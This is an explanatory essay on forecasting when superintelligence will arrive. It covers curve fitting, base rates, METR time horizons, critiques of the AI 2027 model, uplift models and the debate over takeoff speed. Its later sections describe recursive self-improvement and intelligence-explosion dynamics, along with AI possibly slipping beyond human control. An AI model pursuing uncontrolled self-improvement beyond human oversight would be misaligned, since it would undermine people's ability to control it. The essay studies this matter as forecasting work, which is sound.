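The choice between lognormal and Weibull hardly changes the probability for 2027 to 2031, because the forecaster's own answers fix the curve at both ends of that period. It does affect which year is most likely, so with only two points and a preference for one curve, she shouldn't put much weight on 2028 coming out ahead of 2027.

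The choice of curve affects the late dates most, and there it reflects a real belief. On the Weibull curve, the hazard rate stays between about 10% and 13% a year through 2050, which implies that she would learn almost nothing from a long wait about how hard ASI is to build. On the lognormal, the hazard rate falls to about 4.5% a year by 2050, which makes sense if decades of failure would convince her that ASI was harder to build than she had thought. Her answer about 2060 favours the lognormal.

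Some people's answers fit neither a lognormal nor a Weibull curve. Alexander's AGI forecast in Astral Codex Ten reaches 75% in 2045. Counting from the start of 2026, a lognormal curve through his 25% and 50% dates reaches 75% in 2066, and a Weibull curve in 2055. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't generally match three answers.

Adamczewski found the same problem in the AI surveys, where earlier analysts had fitted a gamma curve, another curve set by two numbers, to each researcher's three answers. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method made such errors worse because it counted a five-percentage-point gap equally near 50% and near 99%, although near 99% it is a far bigger change in the odds. Adamczewski prefers log loss, which penalises errors near certainty more heavily, and curves flexible enough to pass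 through all three points.

He also found that none of this made much difference to the survey's overall result, because most of the individual fits were acceptable. A single forecaster can't rely on that, since her own fit might be a bad one. If she has three answers that she trusts, she would do better to draw a smooth line through them by hand than to use a formula that changes them.

### Common faults

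A famous year can pull a forecaster's other estimates toward it. Someone who has just read *AI 2027* may start from 2027 and adjust too little, and someone who has just read a survey may do the same with 2047. A forecaster can check for this by repeating the bisection from the opposite end and seeing whether the median moves.

A starting figure can have the same effect. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, reviewed her predictions for 2025 in Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted that leading AI companies would have annualised revenue of $17 billion that December, apparently by multiplying the $4.5 billion baseline that the survey's organisers supplied. The actual figure was $30.5 billion. A friend later told her that the baseline should have been nearer $6.4 billion, which would have given about $24 billion with the same multiple. She had also underestimated growth, but perhaps half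 of her error came from the baseline.

Round numbers are a milder problem. The median answers in the 2023 survey were all round, which suggests that researchers were choosing from a few familiar values. A forecaster who says "50% by 2030" should ask whether she would also say 50% for 2029 or 2032. If so, she knows her median only to within a few years, and a later revision from 2030 to 2031 means little. Forecasters should avoid 0%, because it implies that no evidence would change their minds. At least half of the researchers whom the survey asked for the probability of full automation of labour within ten years answered 0%, but hardly any of them can have meant it literally.

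An event must also be given at least as high a probability by a later date as by an earlier one. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave the world economy a median 3% chance of growing by more than 15% in some year before 2100. When another question defined "transformative AI" as the same growth, their median was 3.75% by 2070. The medians could only come out in this order if at least one of the 78 forecasters gave the later date a lower probability than the earlier one. The label "transformative AI" probably made some of them think about a different event.

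Adding up yearly hazard rates overstates the chance that ASI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 15% in each year, given that ASI has not arrived earlier, the chance of no arrival in five years is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The chance of arrival is therefore about 56%, not the 75% that addition gives. A forecaster who instead divides 100% among the years directly should assign a probability to "after 2031, or never" first, because otherwise it tends to get whatever is left.

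The last fault comes from breaking ASI into steps. Suppose a sceptic lists five things that must all go right by 2031 and gives each a 70% chance. Multiplying them gives 17%, but that is the right answer only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Suppose instead that all five depend largely on whether current methods keep working, which he thinks is 60% likely. Each step has a 95% chance if they do and a 32.5% chance if they don't. Every step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now 47%. The simple product was too low by a factor of nearly three, and the error would be larger if he had also ignored ways to reach ASI that skip a step.

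A forecaster can avoid treating the steps as independent by estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave the near-full automation of AI research a 10% chance by the end of 2026, and AI better than the top human experts in every domain a 5% chance. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 0.5%. But she expected the second mainly as a result of the first, and such an AI could presumably do AI research as well, so her numbers imply about a 50% chance of the second if the first happened.

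People who expect ASI early tend to make the opposite mistake. Each step added to a story can only lower the probability of the whole, but a story in which AI automates coding, then research, then everything else can seem more likely with every step, because each one explains the next. If each of four steps has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a 41% chance of coming true, which makes it less likely than not even though every step is likely.

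## Testing the hunch against base rates and measured trends

The colleague's first curve gives ASI a 45% chance of arriving from 2027 to 2031, and so far only her own answers support that figure. She can test it by asking how often similar events happen and how quickly AI is improving at the work that would lead to ASI.

### Base rates for something that has never happened

ASI has never arrived, so its observed frequency is zero. It would be a mistake to give it no chance on those grounds, since the same was true of every technology until somebody built it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative in the eighteenth century. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and begin with every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. A given *p* produces *n* failures in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a run of failures makes small values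 of *p* more credible. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of *p*, weighted by that probability:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance of another failure is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), then (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) the year after, and so on. When she multiplies *m* of these fractions together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success in *m* trials comes out as *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

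Most people date AI research from 1956, which makes 70 years without superintelligence. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 5/76, or about 6.6%, that it arrives in the next five years.

That is far below 45%, but the rule would have done badly in the past. In 1956 it would have given AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to correct this in 2021 with what he called semi-informative priors. As Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in a review of such models, Davidson asked what someone could reasonably have believed when the field began, and then updated only on how much research had since failed to produce AI. The forecaster chooses a first-trial probability, *f*, instead of accepting Laplace's one-half. The chance of success within *m* trials becomes

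*m* / (*n* + *m* − 1 + 1/*f*).

If AI research had a 1-in-100 chance of succeeding in its first year, its chance of succeeding from 2027 to 2031 is 2.9%. Starting from a 1-in-300 chance lowers that to 1.3%.

The 70 failures also help to choose between these starting points. The chance of 70 failures in a row was only 1 in 71 under Laplace's version but 81% under the 1-in-300 version. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now favour the second by about 57 to one. Davidson's method makes the same update across a family of rules, moving weight away from those that gave early success a high probability.

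The answer from Laplace's rule depends heavily on the starting year. A forecaster who thinks only modern neural networks count might start in 2012, which leaves 14 failures and raises the answer from 6.6% to 25%. If the first trial is given a 1-in-300 chance of success, the same change raises the answer only from 1.3% to 1.6%, because a few dozen failures barely change the estimate of somebody who already expected to wait centuries.

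Then there is the question of what counts as a trial. Replacing years with months barely affects Laplace's answer, which becomes 60/901, or 6.7%. Replacing years with researcher-years or units of computing power can change it enormously, since the next five years will contain far more of both than any five years before. Suppose research effort has doubled every decade since 1956. The next five years will then hold about 53 times as much effort as the first decade did, compared with 127 times in all 70 years so far, and Laplace's rule gives 53/181, or 29%. (The forecaster also has to choose a new first-trial probability, because a 50% chance for the first researcher-year is even sillier than 50% for the first year.)

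After weighing such choices, Davidson estimated a 6% chance by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI lists two other models based on long-run history, one using the rate of past AI insights and the other using past jumps in economic growth. Each gave 8% by 2050. All three models concern AGI or AI that transforms the economy, so the figures for ASI could only be lower.

### What the base rate is worth now

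These models would produce the same estimate whether today's AI could run a research project or could barely write a sentence. They leave out nearly everything a forecaster in 2026 knows, so they are poor forecasts. They are more useful for showing how far the rest of the evidence has to move the estimate.

Laplace's 6.6% is odds of 5 to 71, and the colleague's 45% is odds of 45 to 55. To move from the first to the second, she needs evidence that is about 12 times as likely if ASI arrives by 2031 as if it doesn't. If she starts from 1.3%, she needs evidence that is about 60 times as likely.

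Suppose she is 90% sure that AI in 2026 would look about as capable as it does if ASI were coming by 2031. To justify the factor of 12, she must think that only about 8% of the worlds without ASI by 2031 would have AI this capable by now. Someone who expects ASI in 2045 would disagree, and say that 2026 looks much as he would have predicted. They disagree largely about how closely today's abilities are tied to superintelligence, and a rule that counts failures can't settle that.

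### An early attempt to measure the distance

Forecasters needed something measurable that plausibly led to advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model used computing power to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first used biological comparisons, called anchors, to estimate how much computation it might take to train such a system. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and another was all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. Others used the size of the brain or the genome to guess how large the AI model would have to be. She weighted the anchors, then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, more efficient algorithms and bigger budgets.

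Epoch AI reports that the estimates ranged from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. The model's median was 2052, with an 8% chance by 2030. Two years later Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had lowered her estimate of what AI would need to be able to do. Epoch AI's staff still found the model the most convincing of the explicit models they reviewed. But nobody could tell which anchor was right, and the model had no input for measurements of what existing AI could do.

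### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed measuring a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts over a hundred tasks, usually six times each. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, taken from the same curve, is much shorter.

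The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a task takes humans, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The humans were also new to the material, so somebody who already knew the project might need much less than two hours for a task that took them two hours.

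In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196.5 days since 2019, but at 130.8 days from 2023 on. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

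A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January figures, had estimated the same rate and argued that it would probably fall in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, and couldn't keep expanding it that fast once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

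The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR had too few tasks that the best models failed, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable until it added harder ones. METR (2026) also reported in March that fixing one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

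In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that equals only about four months of progress. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people and so underestimated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

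### Which horizon would be enough?

To turn the trend into a date for an Automated Coder (AC), a forecaster has to assume a horizon for the AC, since nobody knows what it would be. The table extends the 50% horizon from 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 196.5 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
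| One working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years | 9.5 | September 2029 | January 2032 |

The answers span more than four years, and whoever fills in the first column has to rely on intuition. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone brought his AC date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an AC.

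A long horizon might not be enough, mainly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Nathan Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. He also thinks METR timed too few people from too narrow a group, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

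METR's results support part of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is harder for a task such as choosing a research direction.

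Companies' data on their own work provide a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

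In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous and impossible tasks, and at about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. If that ratio stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon on real work five doublings, or about 18 months, later than the benchmarks suggest, but Naam says the ratio is growing.

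OpenAI's published percentages suggest that he is right about reliability but that the 50% horizon has grown quickly. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups of tasks are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figure is especially uncertain because it is shorter than any task in either group. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. Still, a company can't replace its programmers with a system that often fails at half-hour jobs, so slow growth in the 80% horizon on real work would be one of the better reasons to expect an AC later than METR's graph implies.

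But Witkin's conclusion goes too far. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research doubles every five months, METR's benchmark tracks something that matters, even if real work is about ten times harder for AI than the benchmark suggests.

### A critique of the *AI 2027* model

A forecast can depend as much on the shape of the curve as on the threshold. In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had used the model to forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an AC. The simpler version of the model extrapolated METR's 80% horizon until it reached each forecaster's threshold, which was six weeks for Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland.

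Each of them put about 40% of the probability on a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The infinite series adds up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

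Titotal thought the authors had given little reason to choose this particular curve, but didn't object to accelerating curves in general. They had also assigned no uncertainty to the starting horizon or to the 10% figure, which was among the most important numbers in the model. Their "exponential" curve sped up too, because they separately assumed that AI would accelerate research. When titotal applied that assumption to earlier years, it implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect was 3–30%.

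Adding detail didn't help, in titotal's view, because METR had only 11 data points. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted those points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The more elaborate version of the model began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. Titotal also found that a graph the team had shared widely, with new AI models plotted on it as they came out, did not come from the forecasting model.

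Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped one of the arguments for the superexponential curve, and promised to clarify how the team had chosen the RE-Bench dates. Titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up had left those dates out. Lifland had already built an updated model before the critique appeared. It included uncertainty about the 10% figure and put his median for a superhuman coder in 2030, about two years later than before.

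Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed with Titotal on the main question and still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. At first they said the critique would not move their median much, though Lifland later said it might. They asked what better model people should use. Titotal offered none and recommended plans that would work across a very wide range of outcomes.

That advice makes sense for someone choosing a plan, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to give a number, and even a flawed model can make her assumptions visible. Titotal was right about the curve. In titotal's reconstruction, the superexponential version with Jurkovic's median inputs reached his six-week threshold in mid-2026, and public models are nowhere near it. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. It would have taken the 50% horizon from about an hour in March 2025 to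 about seven hours by November 2026, but the new measurement is 27 hours. That measurement uses different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but progress seems to have been faster than METR's original trend and slower than the superexponential curve.

Lifland's changing forecasts show how unsettled the matter is. When the old model gave December 2028, he distrusted it enough to forecast 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked like the better forecast. By November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027.

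### The uplift model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that avoids choosing a horizon. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. The simple version needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- a coding uplift of 2x in August 2026;
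- five months for (uplift − 1) to double;
- an uplift of 20x when an AC arrives.

The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

Each number has a weak foundation. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at a geometric mean of 4x. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought that was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment between the two. He based the doubling time on Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x therefore grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling every two months. Correcting for one unusually strong model gave about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo lengthened this to five, partly in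 deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The 20x is slightly below the 32x that the group's full model implies.

| Inputs | Doublings | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Starting uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Starting uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 months | Late 2027 |
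| AC at 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| AC at 100x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |

The threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 100x adds a year, whereas Lifland's and Jurkovic's horizons in 2025 were more than six doublings apart. The doubling time matters most because the whole wait is proportional to it.

Changing one row at a time can also mislead, because the inputs depend on the same evidence. Somebody who believes uplift is 1.04x must think Anthropic's staff badly overestimate it, so she has little reason to trust a doubling time that comes largely from their answers. If she uses a doubling time of ten months instead of five, the AC doesn't arrive until January 2034. The doubling time would be unaffected if staff always exaggerated the excess by the same factor, but if they exaggerated more with each new model, growth would look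 faster than it was.

The group also runs its full model with time horizons or company revenue in place of uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves only a little weight, because he chose the inputs for all three. He did so before seeing the results, but the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured numbers that suited their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another member, got a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 from his version of the model, but cut these to 60% and 80% to allow for things the model leaves out.

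Lifland and colleagues all moved their August dates earlier after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before that, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The arithmetic is still useful because anyone can put in their own numbers.

The colleague distrusts the staff surveys but thinks METR's study was too pessimistic, so she starts at 1.5x in August 2026. She chooses a doubling time of six months and puts the AC at 30x. The excess over 1x must grow from 0.5 to 29, which takes 5.9 doublings, or 35 months, so her AC arrives in July 2029. Her original median for ASI was the end of 2032, almost three and a half years later. She had never thought about that interval, and if she now finds it too long or too short, she has to change one of the dates.

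## Estimating the time from automated research to superintelligence

Many well-known forecasts leave out the time between an Automated Coder (AC) and ASI. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance of AI research with no humans involved by the end of 2028 in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). An AI that can build its own successor could be months or decades from ASI, so Clark's estimate is not a forecast of superintelligence by 2028.

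### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its current model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The model tracks how fast the leading AI company improves its software, meaning the methods that turn computing power into capable AI. That work requires both coding, which covers building and running experiments, and research taste, which covers choosing experiments, learning from them and setting the overall direction.

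In the first stage, AI does more and more of the coding until the automated coder (AC) arrives. This automation speeds up research, but slower growth in chips and staff limits the gain.

The second stage runs from the AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with an AC can write the code for any experiment almost at once, but it has no more chips to run experiments on than before. Eli Lifland recalled on AXRP that in the model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15 times. The gains from better research taste reach a limit later, because a researcher who chooses experiments five times as well gets five times as much out of the same chips. The length of this stage therefore depends heavily on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives and how quickly that taste improves.

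In the third stage, AI does all the research, and each improvement it finds also makes it a better researcher. Its general abilities grow too, passing the thresholds for TED-AI and then ASI. Getting from SAR to ASI takes months in some simulations, but in others the improvements dwindle and ASI arrives only once more chips are available. Forecasters call the period from automated research to superintelligence the takeoff.

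The August revision added a delay that earlier versions left out. A better training method doesn't improve an existing AI, so the company has to train a new one, which takes time. Including this step lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

### When improvement feeds itself

Whether the third stage takes months or many years depends largely on two numbers, which Lifland calls *M* and beta (β). If the company gets no more chips and faster coding no longer helps, only taste can improve. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. In that case, when software efficiency rises tenfold, the AI's taste also improves, and the company does 10^*M* times as much useful research each month. But good ideas run out, so for the next tenfold rise, the company must multiply its accumulated research by 10^β.

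If *S* is the accumulated research, *S* grows at a rate proportional to *S*^(*M*/β). Each doubling of research speed then takes 2^(β/*M* − 1) times as long as the one before. When *M* is larger than β, the doublings keep getting shorter, which the group calls a taste-only singularity.

| Case | β/*M* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* takeoff model | 0.5 | 30% less time than the last | 10 months |
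| Break-even | 1 | The same time as the last | 30 months |
| Lifland's median, December 2025 | 1.3 | 20% more time than the last | 6½ years |

The last column assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that AI doesn't reach the limits of intelligence on the way. Ten doublings make research about a thousand times as fast, and a modest change in β/*M* can change the time this takes from within a year to most of a decade.

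In Lifland's median case, taste alone does not cause an explosion, although the doublings got faster in 38% of his simulations. The full model also includes the extra chips that companies will buy during a takeoff. With his settings, it gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. His main reasons were that AI would also automate chip design, chip production and other parts of the economy, and that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. In August, Brendan Halstead capped the takeoff at ten, five or two years in some of his simulations, to allow for automated chip production, and in a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months for steps that the model might be missing.

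The model's inputs are less certain than its equations. The group estimates β from the history of AI software since the 2010s. To estimate *M*, it asks researchers how much more the best of them get from an experiment than the median researcher does, then uses AI's progress in other fields to guess how quickly AI will cross that range. Lifland said that essentially nobody had publicly studied how AI's research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model very much for the date of the AC, and he trusts it even less for takeoff.

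### The case for a short gap

Tom Davidson's base-rate method gave AGI a 6% chance by 2030, but he thinks progress could be very fast once AI can do the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Daniel Eth compared how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. They found that software probably improves faster. If so, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. The first AI that could fully automate AI development might then produce far more advanced systems within months. Eth and Davidson expect limited chips and long training runs to slow this down, but they think companies could find ways around both.

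Their method counts research in units of labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research AI does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, a company ends up with millions of AI workers waiting for humans to finish the remaining tasks. When capability improves without efficiency, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

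An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency barely meets the requirement. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion followed in 49% of the simulations. That share rose from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. In this model, an explosion can happen even if humans always do some of the research tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. However, Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training, so 49% is probably too high for the real world.

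According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic now states in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This is evidence that the company's lawyers and managers take the possibility seriously, although companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings. Faster progress also need not be self-sustaining.

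### The case for a long gap

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the current strength of the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. They measure AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9%, though it has been rising. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the shortfall is much larger and that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

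By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold, and Tadepalli's central estimates already put it above the threshold. Such different answers are unsurprising, because published estimates of how fast AI software improves range from about three to ten times a year. The 9% figure also comes from a period when humans still did much of the research. The colleague is estimating a gap that begins after AI has taken over the coding, when the loop should be stronger, so a shortfall now is only weak evidence that the gap will be long.

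Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, who studies the economics of AI, and others, which found that past software discoveries don't make new ones easy enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They cite Eth and Davidson for the same finding. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it can therefore agree that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI labour will grow fast enough to make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2025 paper by Erdil among those suggesting that a shortage of good data could hold AI back, though other researchers have found that most new methods get more out of the same data.

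Computing power may be the most serious obstacle, because AI companies learn mainly by running experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have to wait to run theirs. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their main model implied that extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips, which suggests a short gap between automated research and superintelligence. But they warned that chips could remain the limit if progress depends on experiments as large as the best models. Both are on Cunningham's team, which now describes their results as inconclusive.

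Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their main budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

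These are failures of research taste, the skill that matters most after the AC. The evidence is thin because it comes from two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. It is also becoming outdated, since the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Kirgis and colleagues already planned to try newer models. Repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Even so, their test is closer to what an SAR would have to do than a benchmark with a score to maximise is.

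Two of those researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are also the best-known critics of the takeoff idea. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming agents beyond human control. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarize one as the view that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as expecting self-improving AI to follow the same pattern. His evidence for slow adoption included Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, had been using its reasoning models on a given day.

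Slow adoption would delay ASI's effects on the economy more than ASI itself, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, however slowly its customers adopt it.

Narayanan's later response to Anthropic's data on automated work also applies inside the companies. He expects AI to do any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving humans with the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. A company could then automate 100% of its listed tasks and still depend on people. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and deliver new features only moderately faster. He also worries that researchers using similar models will have similar ideas, so the field could learn less even if each researcher produces more.

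Narayanan allows that AI may soon overcome the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues found, and he doesn't rest his argument on them. He also wants to keep the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he suggests regulating research that runs without it. The long gap he expects between automated research and superintelligence therefore depends partly on a choice he hopes society will make, which a forecaster should count separately from technical limits.

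Replies from the other side vary in quality. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but doesn't answer its argument. Tadepalli's model gives a better answer. In it, an explosion can happen even if humans keep doing the work between tasks, provided that work shrinks quickly, but nobody has yet measured how quickly it is shrinking. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position, accepting that AI is improving itself but not that this leads to a fast takeoff.

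Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they found it hard to see a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Forecasters don't need a middle ground, because they can give some probability to a takeoff of a few months and some to one of several decades. This is why reasonable distributions for the time from automated research to superintelligence are so wide.

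### Adding the stages together

Earlier in 2026, Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for the AC and 2036 for ASI, four years apart. But his median for the gap was only two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Both figures can be right because one slow stage is enough to make ASI late, while ASI comes early only if both stages go quickly. When the time each stage might take has a long tail, the median total time is therefore usually longer than the sum of the stages' medians.

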